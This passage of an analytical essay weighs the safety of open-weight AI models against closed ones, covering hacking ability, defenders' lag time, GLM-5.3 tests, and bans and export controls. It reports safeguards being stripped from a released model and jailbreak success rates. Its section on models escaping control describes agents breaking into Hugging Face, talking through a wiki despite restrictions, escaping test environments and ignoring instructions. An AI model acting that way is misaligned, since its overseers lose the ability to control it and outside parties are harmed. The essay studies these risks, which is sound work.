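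Amodei cited this research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* is more cautious. It says that the company hasn't used the method in any Claude model and may never do so, and that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to useful work, such as attacking and defending computers. Specialised knowledge about biological viruses looks easier to isolate. If that holds for larger models, developers could remove some of the knowledge that worries Amodei most and still give defenders the hacking skills that the letter says they need.

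Nobody has yet demonstrated this on a leading model. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the filtered models and 560 times as many as the largest modular one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says researchers still don't know how to rigorously estimate the worst an open-weight model could do after tampering.

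## Do open models matter less for safety if they trail the frontier?

Until somebody shows that safeguards built into the weights work in a leading model, the main reassurance about open models is that they trail the best closed ones. People who offer this reassurance may have any of five arguments in mind:

- New dangers appear first in closed models, where developers and governments can study them.
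- The lag gives defenders time to prepare.
- Defenders have stronger tools than attackers.
- A trailing model adds little to what attackers can already do.
- AI systems are likeliest to escape human control when they are the most capable, and the most capable ones are closed.

Someone can accept one of these and reject another. For instance, the lag might give plenty of warning about a danger that nobody can fix in time.

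### Early warning

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why new abilities tend to appear first at the developers with the most computing power. As chips and training methods improve, training a model to a given level costs less. More developers can then reach that level, but the richest can use the same improvements to train better models and stay ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore want the leading developers to test their models for new dangers and share what they learn, and governments to prepare for those abilities to spread to many others.

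Publishing a model's weights makes its abilities spread more suddenly than falling training costs would. Once one developer has paid for a training run, everyone else can download the result instead of paying for their own.

Such a warning came in April 2026, when two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began tracking it in 2023. International warnings followed. No open model could match their hacking ability at the time.

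Closed models might give no warning of a particular skill if an open developer's model developed it first. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both still beat it at building attacks, so closed models had shown the more dangerous skill first. But open models could trail by several months overall and still lead in some skills, especially those that closed developers avoid teaching their models.

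### How much time defenders need

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the period between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability the *adaptation buffer*. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that governments should use this period to strengthen society's defences, because trying to stop an ability from spreading would require increasingly intrusive controls. AISI calls much the same thing preparation time.

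Whether the period is long enough depends on the defence. Let L be the lag, and let D be the time defenders need, counted from the day the ability first appears in a closed model. People are then exposed for

exposure = max(0, D − L)

which means D − L if the defence takes longer than the lag, and zero otherwise.

If open models trail the frontier by 4.5 months, a software company that needs two months to repair a flaw and get the repair to its customers finishes two and a half months before open models catch up. But if a defence against a new biological threat takes two years, people go without it for 19.5 months after open models catch up. These figures are illustrative, and Amodei and his critics disagree about how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

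A change in the lag matters most for defences that take about as long as the lag. If L fell to one month, the software company's customers would go from no exposure to one month. The biological exposure, already long, would rise from 19.5 months to 23. Even a seven-month lag is far too short for dangers that take years to defend against, so they would remain a problem whether the lag was four months or seven.

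Defenders don't know in advance how far open models will trail the frontier. AISI says it is uncertain whether the gap will change, and warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps of April 2026. Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag in hacking ability range from about four months to the six or seven that Barry reported, so a cautious defender would plan for about four.

The other half of the formula is easy to underestimate because a repair protects only the people who install it. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, expected attackers to make more use of publicly known flaws that many organisations haven't patched. Anthropic later had GLM-5.3 build an attack on one such flaw for $20.40. Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, so D has to run until users have installed the repair. A hospital with old equipment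 can take much longer than two months to do that.

If a closed developer misjudges how long a defence will take, it can tighten its safeguards or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up both options, so the same mistake does more lasting damage when the model is open.

The formula measures how long the exposure lasts, not how much harm occurs during it. A week in which anyone can break into banks might be worse than a year in which anyone can deface small websites.

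### Who can use the time

In 2026, Anthropic tried to make use of the lag. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, withheld it from commercial release, and gave trusted defenders access through Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a model of similar ability.

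This is good evidence that defenders can do a lot in a few months. It is less clear how much safer it made people, because the figure counts flaws found rather than flaws repaired. Some of those flaws might also have been too obscure or hard to exploit for anyone to attack.

Teams outside such a programme get much less from the lag. If a team can start work only s months after the ability appears, the exposure becomes max(0, s + D − L). With the same illustrative lag of 4.5 months:

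| Defender | Wait before starting | Time the work takes | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company with early access | None | 2 months | None |
| Software company that gets access late | 3 months | 2 months | 0.5 months |
| Small team that has to wait for open weights | 4.5 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Biological defence programme with early access | None | 24 months | 19.5 months |

The small team starts on the same day as the attackers, so the lag gives it no time to prepare. It may still benefit from others' work, for example if a member of Project Glasswing has repaired a program the team uses.

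Z.ai made this problem part of its case for releasing GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that the company wanted open-source developers and smaller security teams to have advanced tools, instead of leaving a few closed developers in control of them. In a post that Axios quotes, Z.ai wrote that the open world "must also have an open shield". The company says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

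Closed developers could reach many of the same teams by admitting more of them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models best at building attacks. But registration takes effort, and some teams won't know they need to register or won't qualify.

A developer can also waste part of the lag by keeping quiet about a model it has finished but not released, because defenders can't use that time unless the developer warns them.

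### Whether stronger tools are enough

The security researcher Joshua Saxe believes defenders have the advantage if they adopt AI quickly. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) points out that defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more chips. They also control the software under attack and can check it with AI before releasing it. He adds that defenders have more to gain because they are already losing.

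The chance to check software first is the best of these advantages. The number of defenders matters less, because most of them protect their own systems, while an attacker can look for the weakest one.

A defender with a stronger model may still miss flaws that the attacker finds. Suppose the attacker's model can find 20 flaws in a program and the defender's better model can find 30. If those 30 include all of the attacker's 20, the defender can repair them in time. But if they include only 15 of the 20, the attacker can still find five flaws that the defender missed, and may need only one. The overlap between the flaws the two models find therefore matters as much as which model is better, and benchmark scores don't measure that overlap.

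Saxe concludes that what matters is "who adopts the capabilities in what way and how fast". That fits the evidence from Project Glasswing and explains why the lag between models can be misleading. An attacker who immediately adopts a four-month-old model has a better tool than a company that takes a year to buy the newest one.

### What a trailing model adds

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what people could do without it. A release may add little to what skilled hackers can do. Saxe argues that a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation it wants by traditional methods. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, an Axios article from June 2026, reports that researchers could already find many of the same flaws as the Mythos model without using it. Saxe also notes that criminals have had AI tools for deceiving people for a few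 years and haven't completely changed how they work.

An open model probably adds more to the abilities of people with less skill. Someone who couldn't previously attack a company at all gains more from a capable model than an intelligence agency does. The marginal risk of a release therefore depends on who uses the model, and evidence about expert attackers isn't enough to determine what happens when many more people can attempt an attack.

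An open model's marginal risk also depends on which model it is compared with. Supporters of open models often argue that a new one adds no risk because the best closed model is better, but an attacker may not be able to use the closed model. Fasano and colleagues found that simulated attackers using simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same techniques never worked on safeguarded Claude models. A somewhat weaker model that complies may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that refuses and reports the request.

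Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that GLM-5.2 is the more urgent threat, even though it was well behind Mythos at hacking. He writes that most of the criminal economy doesn't depend on any single difficult task. A model that criminals can run in private could help them with many ordinary ones, such as breaking into a network, staying there and moving from one victim's system to the next. Elsewhere he adds that attackers can train an open model further for hacking, and that they are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models whose developers watch for misuse.

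However, Lambert argues that the public record links most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models, according to Blanco (2026) on the Spanish-language Donweb blog. If safeguards on closed models often fail in practice, an open release adds less risk than Anthropic's comparison implies. Anthropic tested its own safeguards against a few simple techniques, but a determined attacker will try others.

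The lag between two models also doesn't measure how much harm the weaker one can do. In another of Anthropic's tests, which Blanco describes, models tried to take full control of programs with known weaknesses. Neither GLM-5.2 nor the closed Claude Opus 4.6 ever succeeded. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced two months after GLM-5.2, succeeded in 4% of attempts. It was about as far behind the closed frontier as GLM-5.2 had been, but it could do something that no earlier open model in the test could.

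Comparing each release only with the one before it creates a similar problem. If ten releases in a row each raised the number of successful attacks by 7%, every one of them would look harmless, but together they would almost double it:

1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.97

The marginal-risk argument is strongest when attackers already have easy access to an equally useful tool, so the existence of a better model that they can't use does little to support it.

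### GLM-5.3 as a test case

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, a little over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and released the weights about two weeks later. People had spent those months predicting what would happen when anyone could download a model of that ability. The results left little doubt that GLM-5.3 was close to it:

| Anthropic's test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
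|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks on part of the Chrome browser, 410 attempts | 50 | 56 |
| Full control of a program, 100 tasks | 4% of attempts | 6% of attempts |

A difference of six in 410 attempts could easily be due to chance. Anthropic also had an expert work with GLM-5.3 over a day, though the expert spent less than an hour attending to it. The model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a working attack, which Anthropic says it reported to the browser's developer.

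Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if customers think open ones are dangerous, but other testers reached similar conclusions. In its September 17 assessment, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

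Anthropic's evidence on the safeguards is weaker than its evidence on ability. Blanco cites The Decoder's observation that the safeguards test didn't run any code, so it measured whether the model would cooperate with an attacker, not whether the attack would have worked. Even so, several developers published versions of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed within days of its release. Anthropic's own team removed them on its first attempt, for about $4,400.

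None of these tests shows how much harm the release caused. In April, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic wrote that if such abilities spread, the consequences "could be severe". In early October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert replied that there was little public sign that much had changed. Blanco reports that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model by then.

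Lambert went further and suggested that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos itself in April. He expected that attacks would have increased, but that the release would have sped up existing trends rather than caused a sudden change. Lambert builds open models and supports them, and he acknowledges that he isn't a cybersecurity expert.

His conclusion about April doesn't follow from what happened after August. By the time attackers could download GLM-5.3, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months and had found thousands of flaws with it. If little went wrong, such models may be less dangerous than people feared, or the preparation may have worked. To tell which, somebody would have to test GLM-5.3 on the software as it was in April, before the repairs, and count the serious flaws it could find and exploit.

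### After "Black October"

In October, soon after Lambert's reply, so many serious flaws came to light that people began calling the month "Black October". They included PHP2Shell, which affected the programming language PHP, and flaws in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance also paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited his argument on October 30. He largely stood by it but wrote that he was "nervous about it". He conceded that "fine" was a poor word for a period in which the software industry would have to change how it works, at considerable cost. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability but not collapse.

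The October events are weak evidence against open models. Disclosing a flaw isn't the same as using it in an attack, and Lambert writes that developers were working on fixes. He also points out that thefts from cryptocurrency companies were common long before these models, so the Binance case proves little.

The months before GLM-5.3's release weren't long enough to clean up widely used software. In October, more than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, people were still finding critical flaws in popular tools. In the formula, D for the internet as a whole was longer than the lag, even though it may be a few weeks for a single flaw.

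Lambert also explains why a flaw doesn't lead directly to harm. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get people to visit the page and then profit from the files. Each step gives defenders another chance to notice the attack, although a model that helps with every step, as Saxe fears, would reduce that protection.

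### What a lack of reported attacks can show

For the public to learn that an attacker used GLM-5.3, somebody has to discover the attack, work out which model the attacker used and then publish the finding. Suppose there have been n serious attacks and each has a probability q of leading to such a report. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no reports at all is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If there are ten attacks and q is 5%, the chance that none is reported is about 60%. It would take 59 attacks to bring that chance below 5%. If q is 50%, the chance that all ten go unreported is about one in a thousand. Nobody knows the true value of q, but it is probably low in the first months after a release, because investigations take time and a stolen file doesn't show which model the thief used.

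Misuse of closed models is also more likely to be reported. Anthropic or OpenAI can find misuse in its own records and publish an account of it, while a criminal who runs GLM-5.3 on private computers leaves no such record with Z.ai. So although most documented cases involve closed models, most actual cases may not. In August, the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. But an agent is the program around a model, so the finding doesn't show which model they used.

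If the release had led to long power cuts, or to hospitals and banks failing in many countries at once, the public would have noticed, even without knowing which model was responsible. The lack of such events in September is evidence against the most alarming predictions, at least for the first few weeks. It is much weaker evidence against a gradual rise in theft and extortion, which could be under way without anyone being able to trace it to the release.

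Lambert is right that the warnings were specific enough to be proven wrong, but there hasn't been much time for that to happen. According to Blanco, Lambert acknowledges that the true answer will take years.

### Models that escape control

An AI system can also cause harm that nobody asked for, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part. Other agents that OpenAI was testing used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions, and some attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious programs.

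Kapoor and Narayanan write that the AI safety community largely sees these incidents as a crisis of *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In that view, alignment will get harder as agents learn to hide their reasoning, and the most capable systems would be the most likely to escape control. Those systems are closed, so open models would be the wrong focus.

The best-known incidents of 2026 fit this argument because they happened at OpenAI and Anthropic. But open models have this problem too. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) mentions that independent researchers have also found agents escaping from test environments, including one case involving the open-weight Kimi K3. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests separate from its simulated attacks. Ignoring an instruction is much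 less serious than breaking into another company, but it could become serious in a more capable model.

The number of people running a model matters too. Suppose a leading closed model has a 10% chance of a serious escape in a year at the one company that runs it. Suppose a weaker open model has only a 0.1% chance at any one operator, but 1,000 organisations run it independently. The chance of at least one escape is then

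1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

These numbers are invented, and an escape by the weaker model would probably do less damage, but they illustrate how a model can be safer in each place without being safer overall. The developer of a closed model can also stop every copy once it notices a problem, although OpenAI reportedly took days to learn what its models had done to Hugging Face.

For now, the strongest closed models are the greater worry, because they can do the most damage if they escape, and their developers have had trouble containing them. An open model will probably match them within months, and many of the people who run it will have less experience and weaker monitoring than OpenAI. The lag helps only if developers learn how to control such models in the meantime and share what they learn. Nobody can yet quantify D for that work.

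## Should open models be held back?

A gap between closed and open models helps defenders who can finish their work before it closes, so some people want to maintain it deliberately. A developer can delay publishing weights or require the model to pass tests first. A government can restrict who uses a model or make it harder to build. Testing is the easiest to justify because it would hold back only the models that prove dangerous. Restrictions on use mostly burden companies that obey the law. Waiting and testing achieve little if other capable developers don't do the same.

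### Z.ai's two weeks

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it held back the weights for about two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Selected partners received access first. The company wrote on the model's Hugging Face page that GLM-5.3's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

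Chinese developers typically sell access for 10 to 14 days before they publish weights, so a two-week wait isn't unusual. But Z.ai did wait longer than it had the previous time, when it published GLM-5.2's weights within days of launch.

The new safeguards could do little after the release. Z.ai had added filters for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Filters and monitoring protect only the service that runs them, and outsiders soon removed the refusals. Z.ai also promised to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, but it is hard to see how it could do that while publishing the weights, unless it kept a separate version. The main benefit was therefore the partners' head start, which lengthened the lag by about half a month. That could help a team that had nearly finished a repair but would hardly matter to a defence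 that takes two years.

The delay did very little harm to the ecosystem, and it has a precedent in software. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* compares early access for defenders to responsible disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately so that the vendor can fix it before it becomes public. The comparison stops holding once the model is released, because updating software removes the fixed flaw, but people can still use the model to find new ones.

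Z.ai also chose the length of the delay before it had finished testing. It would make more sense to tie the release date to results, such as the number of serious flaws that partners had found but not yet fixed.

### Keeping open models a year behind

Some people want open models to stay much further behind the frontier. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Some thoughts on open-source AI (copied over from a recent twitter thread)* suggests that they should ideally trail it by a year or two, so that the world can prepare for big risks.

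That would be a large sacrifice at the current pace. If the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, closed models with a 12-month lead could handle tasks

2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

times as long as open ones. With a 24-month lead, the ratio would be about 100. A company that sorts emails might not notice, but a small security team or a start-up competing with users of closed models would.

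No developer can create such a gap alone. If developer i trails the frontier by cᵢ months and then holds its weights for hᵢ months, the public has to wait for

lag = the smallest value of (cᵢ + hᵢ)

Suppose one open-model developer is four months behind the frontier and waits another six to release its model, while a competitor is five months behind and releases immediately. Open models then lag the frontier by five months. The first developer's wait has given defenders one extra month and has probably lost it many of its users.

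### Testing before release

In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei proposed that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He approves of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

A useful test of an open model has to measure what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards. Thinking Machines fine-tuned a version of Inkling, its open-weight model, to comply with harmful requests and tested that version, while four outside organisations examined the original. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It rightly calls such a finding "important but not sufficient", since a series of small increases in risk can add up.

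Thinking Machines would widen access in stages, starting with a monitored API and then letting users fine-tune a model on the company's servers. It says hosted fine-tuning offers most of the benefits of openness while letting the company revoke access. Thinking Machines sells such a service. Hosted fine-tuning wouldn't give customers a model that nobody can take away. The company admits that it hasn't worked out what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next.

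Governments aren't ready to vet models before release either. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after the weights came out. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for mandatory vetting, says CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for reliable and systematic testing. Without more staff and a deadline, the wait for testing would delay even harmless models. The White House's August framework for reviewing models before release is voluntary and leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

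In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) objects to that exemption. He argues that releasing weights is a business decision and shouldn't excuse a developer from reducing foreseeable risks. He also wants a ban on models that fail the review. Most people download weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and the US government can give orders to the companies that run those sites and servers. He compares the ban to gun laws, which he says improve public safety even though some criminals evade them.

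Such a ban would keep a dangerous model away from casual users, but less reliably from skilled attackers. Meta says Muse Spark Open can run on high-end desktop computers, and GLM-5.3 is smaller, with 753 billion weights. An attacker with a copy of GLM-5.3 might therefore not need a cloud company.

MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach foreign hosts, and looks to cooperation with China. Amodei also says testing would have to be global, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because they threaten China too. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* points out that China already screens models before their public release, although it checks them against its content rules.

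Mandatory testing departs from the software tradition, in which people generally publish code without asking permission. This is justified for a model if testers show that, without its safeguards, it lets people do serious harm they couldn't do with the tools they already have. For models well below that level, the tests would add expense without improving safety.

### The ban that Washington considered

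Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 American officials considered restricting Chinese models through an official warning, draft supply-chain rules, and an order making American hosts liable for security breaches. They also considered using the Entity List, a trade blacklist that requires American companies to get a licence before exporting to the firms on it. Colleagues who feared the plans would stifle innovation blocked them all. According to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026), a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but in June 2026 the administration again held off, this time to avoid friction with Beijing.

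Kimi K3 revived the idea in July. Officials debated sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. According to Just Security, Lambert doubted that Fable 5 had played much part, because Anthropic had offered it to the public for only about 18 days before K3 appeared.

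Opponents made several arguments:

- David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".
- Michele Catasta, the president of the software company Replit, told Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, that a ban would set "an awful precedent" and that Chinese models could help keep prices down.
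- Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that losing Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

Forlini also points out that everyone commenting on the issue had a business interest in preventing a ban. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, while Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Both could be true, because Amodei wants tighter limits on chips and distillation, which would hurt the same rivals.

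Amodei himself gave the best argument against the ban. Preventing legitimate American businesses from using a model doesn't stop criminals from misusing it, because the criminals are unlikely to be those businesses. He is more afraid that an authoritarian government will build a more powerful model than any in the United States, perhaps in secret and for its own military, and a ban wouldn't prevent that either.

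The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. By mid-October it hadn't blacklisted any company over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower response, including limits on government purchases. A blacklist might not have achieved much. Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025, yet Hugging Face could still run Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026, because the list restricts what Americans sell to a company and doesn't stop them from downloading its weights.

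The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) returned to the subject in November in a joint report with the House's China committee. The committees' chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. They concede that a model is far harder to trace than a radio on a tower, because people can download, adapt and rename it. They also cite breaches at several South Korean banks in September and October, in which, according to public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is stronger evidence of actual harm than anything yet made public about GLM-5.3, although it doesn't show that the attacker needed the DeepSeek model. An American ban on using such models wouldn't have protected the Korean banks.

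Evidence that a model endangers law-abiding users would be a better reason to restrict its use. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites tests in which Chinese models were far easier to hijack than American ones, and several wrote less secure code for some users than for others. If those results hold for current models, they justify keeping the models out of government networks and power stations, but not stopping a start-up from using one to cut costs.

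### Slowing the developers down

A government can also widen the lag by limiting what developers have to work with. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious one because they can't be downloaded.

An American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres took effect on November 19, 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation.

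If the sources are right, restricting distillation can delay a leading open model, and one country can widen the gap for a time. But Z.ai released GLM-5.4 that same week and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. Chip controls also slow harmless models as much as dangerous ones, which hurts start-ups and researchers who rely on Chinese weights.

### Brooks on the burden of proof

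Ben Brooks argues against deliberately keeping open models behind closed ones in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He wrote it after Meta cited safety as a reason to keep its best models closed and OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before its stronger closed model, GPT-5.

Brooks wants governments to permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. He argues that model developers are one safeguard among several, because banks can block payments, software companies can repair flaws, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. Licensing and liability rules fall hardest on open developers, who can't monitor or recall their models. He warns of "digital feudalism", in which small businesses and public agencies must "rent their digital plows from a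 handful of companies".

Brooks's essay appeared seven months before Mythos Preview, and his claim that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages" no longer holds for hacking. His rule about the burden of proof doesn't depend on that claim. The rule is reasonable for software flaws, where testers can measure what a model does and most damage can be repaired, but it is harder to accept for biology, where the first convincing evidence might be an outbreak.

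Brooks would accept compulsory outside evaluation before release, if necessary, along with a written account of the developer's decision. That brings him close to Amodei on testing, but they seem further apart on what should happen when the results are unclear. Brooks would let the developer publish, while Amodei doesn't set a rule in his statement.

### Rewarding safer releases

Two American proposals would encourage open releases and attach safety conditions to them. One, from the Manhattan Institute, responds to the leading AI companies' request that Congress let them cooperate against theft and distillation without breaking competition law. The institute would grant this "safe harbor" only to companies that commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models pass independent risk evaluations. It argues that American open releases are currently one-offs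 that nobody can plan around.

With a schedule, start-ups and defenders would know roughly when to expect a given level of ability. The United States could adopt it alone, since it only adds models to the market. But it would work only if companies valued the legal protection more than the income they gave up. A Chinese competitor could also still release a more dangerous model sooner.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, calls prohibition "a big mistake" because it would leave the rest of the world to Chinese models. He wants the government to promise American developers tens of billions of dollars, paid only when they deliver open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. He also suggests that closed developers sell the right to distil their models. The United States could then share its safety methods with China, as it once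 shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

Even $10 billion would be about 46 times what Z.ai spent on research computing in the year to mid-2025, so money on this scale could produce strong models. But it wouldn't stop criminals from choosing less safe ones. Hedlin's plan reduces misuse only if the safety methods work on leading models, which nobody has yet shown, and Chinese developers also adopt them.

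### European and Chinese rules

The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties if the licence lets people use, change and share the model and the developer publishes the weights and basic information about the design. Models that pose a "systemic risk" are not exempt, and the law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
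|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce serious risks, and report incidents | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model doesn't qualify for the exemption if its licence requires large users to get separate permission. Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open therefore probably don't qualify, even though anyone can download them.

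The training threshold is a poor guide to danger. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 stayed well under the threshold, yet it scored almost as high as GPT-5. The Commission can add smaller models to the list if they are capable enough, but it must first identify them. Brooks also objects that developers who cross the threshold face uncertain duties and liability. A law that relied on tests of what a model can do would avoid both problems.

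China's draft export controls of October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they would apply to deploying restricted models overseas but not to foreign customers' use of them through a website, app or API. The American order against Fable 5, by contrast, treated such access as an export. The Chinese draft would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

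The exemption reflects the fact that nobody can recall published weights. However, a new model would still need a simplified licence, which the government could refuse. The House committees report that Beijing has considered limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so a refusal by Beijing would probably widen the lag more than any US ban on using the models.
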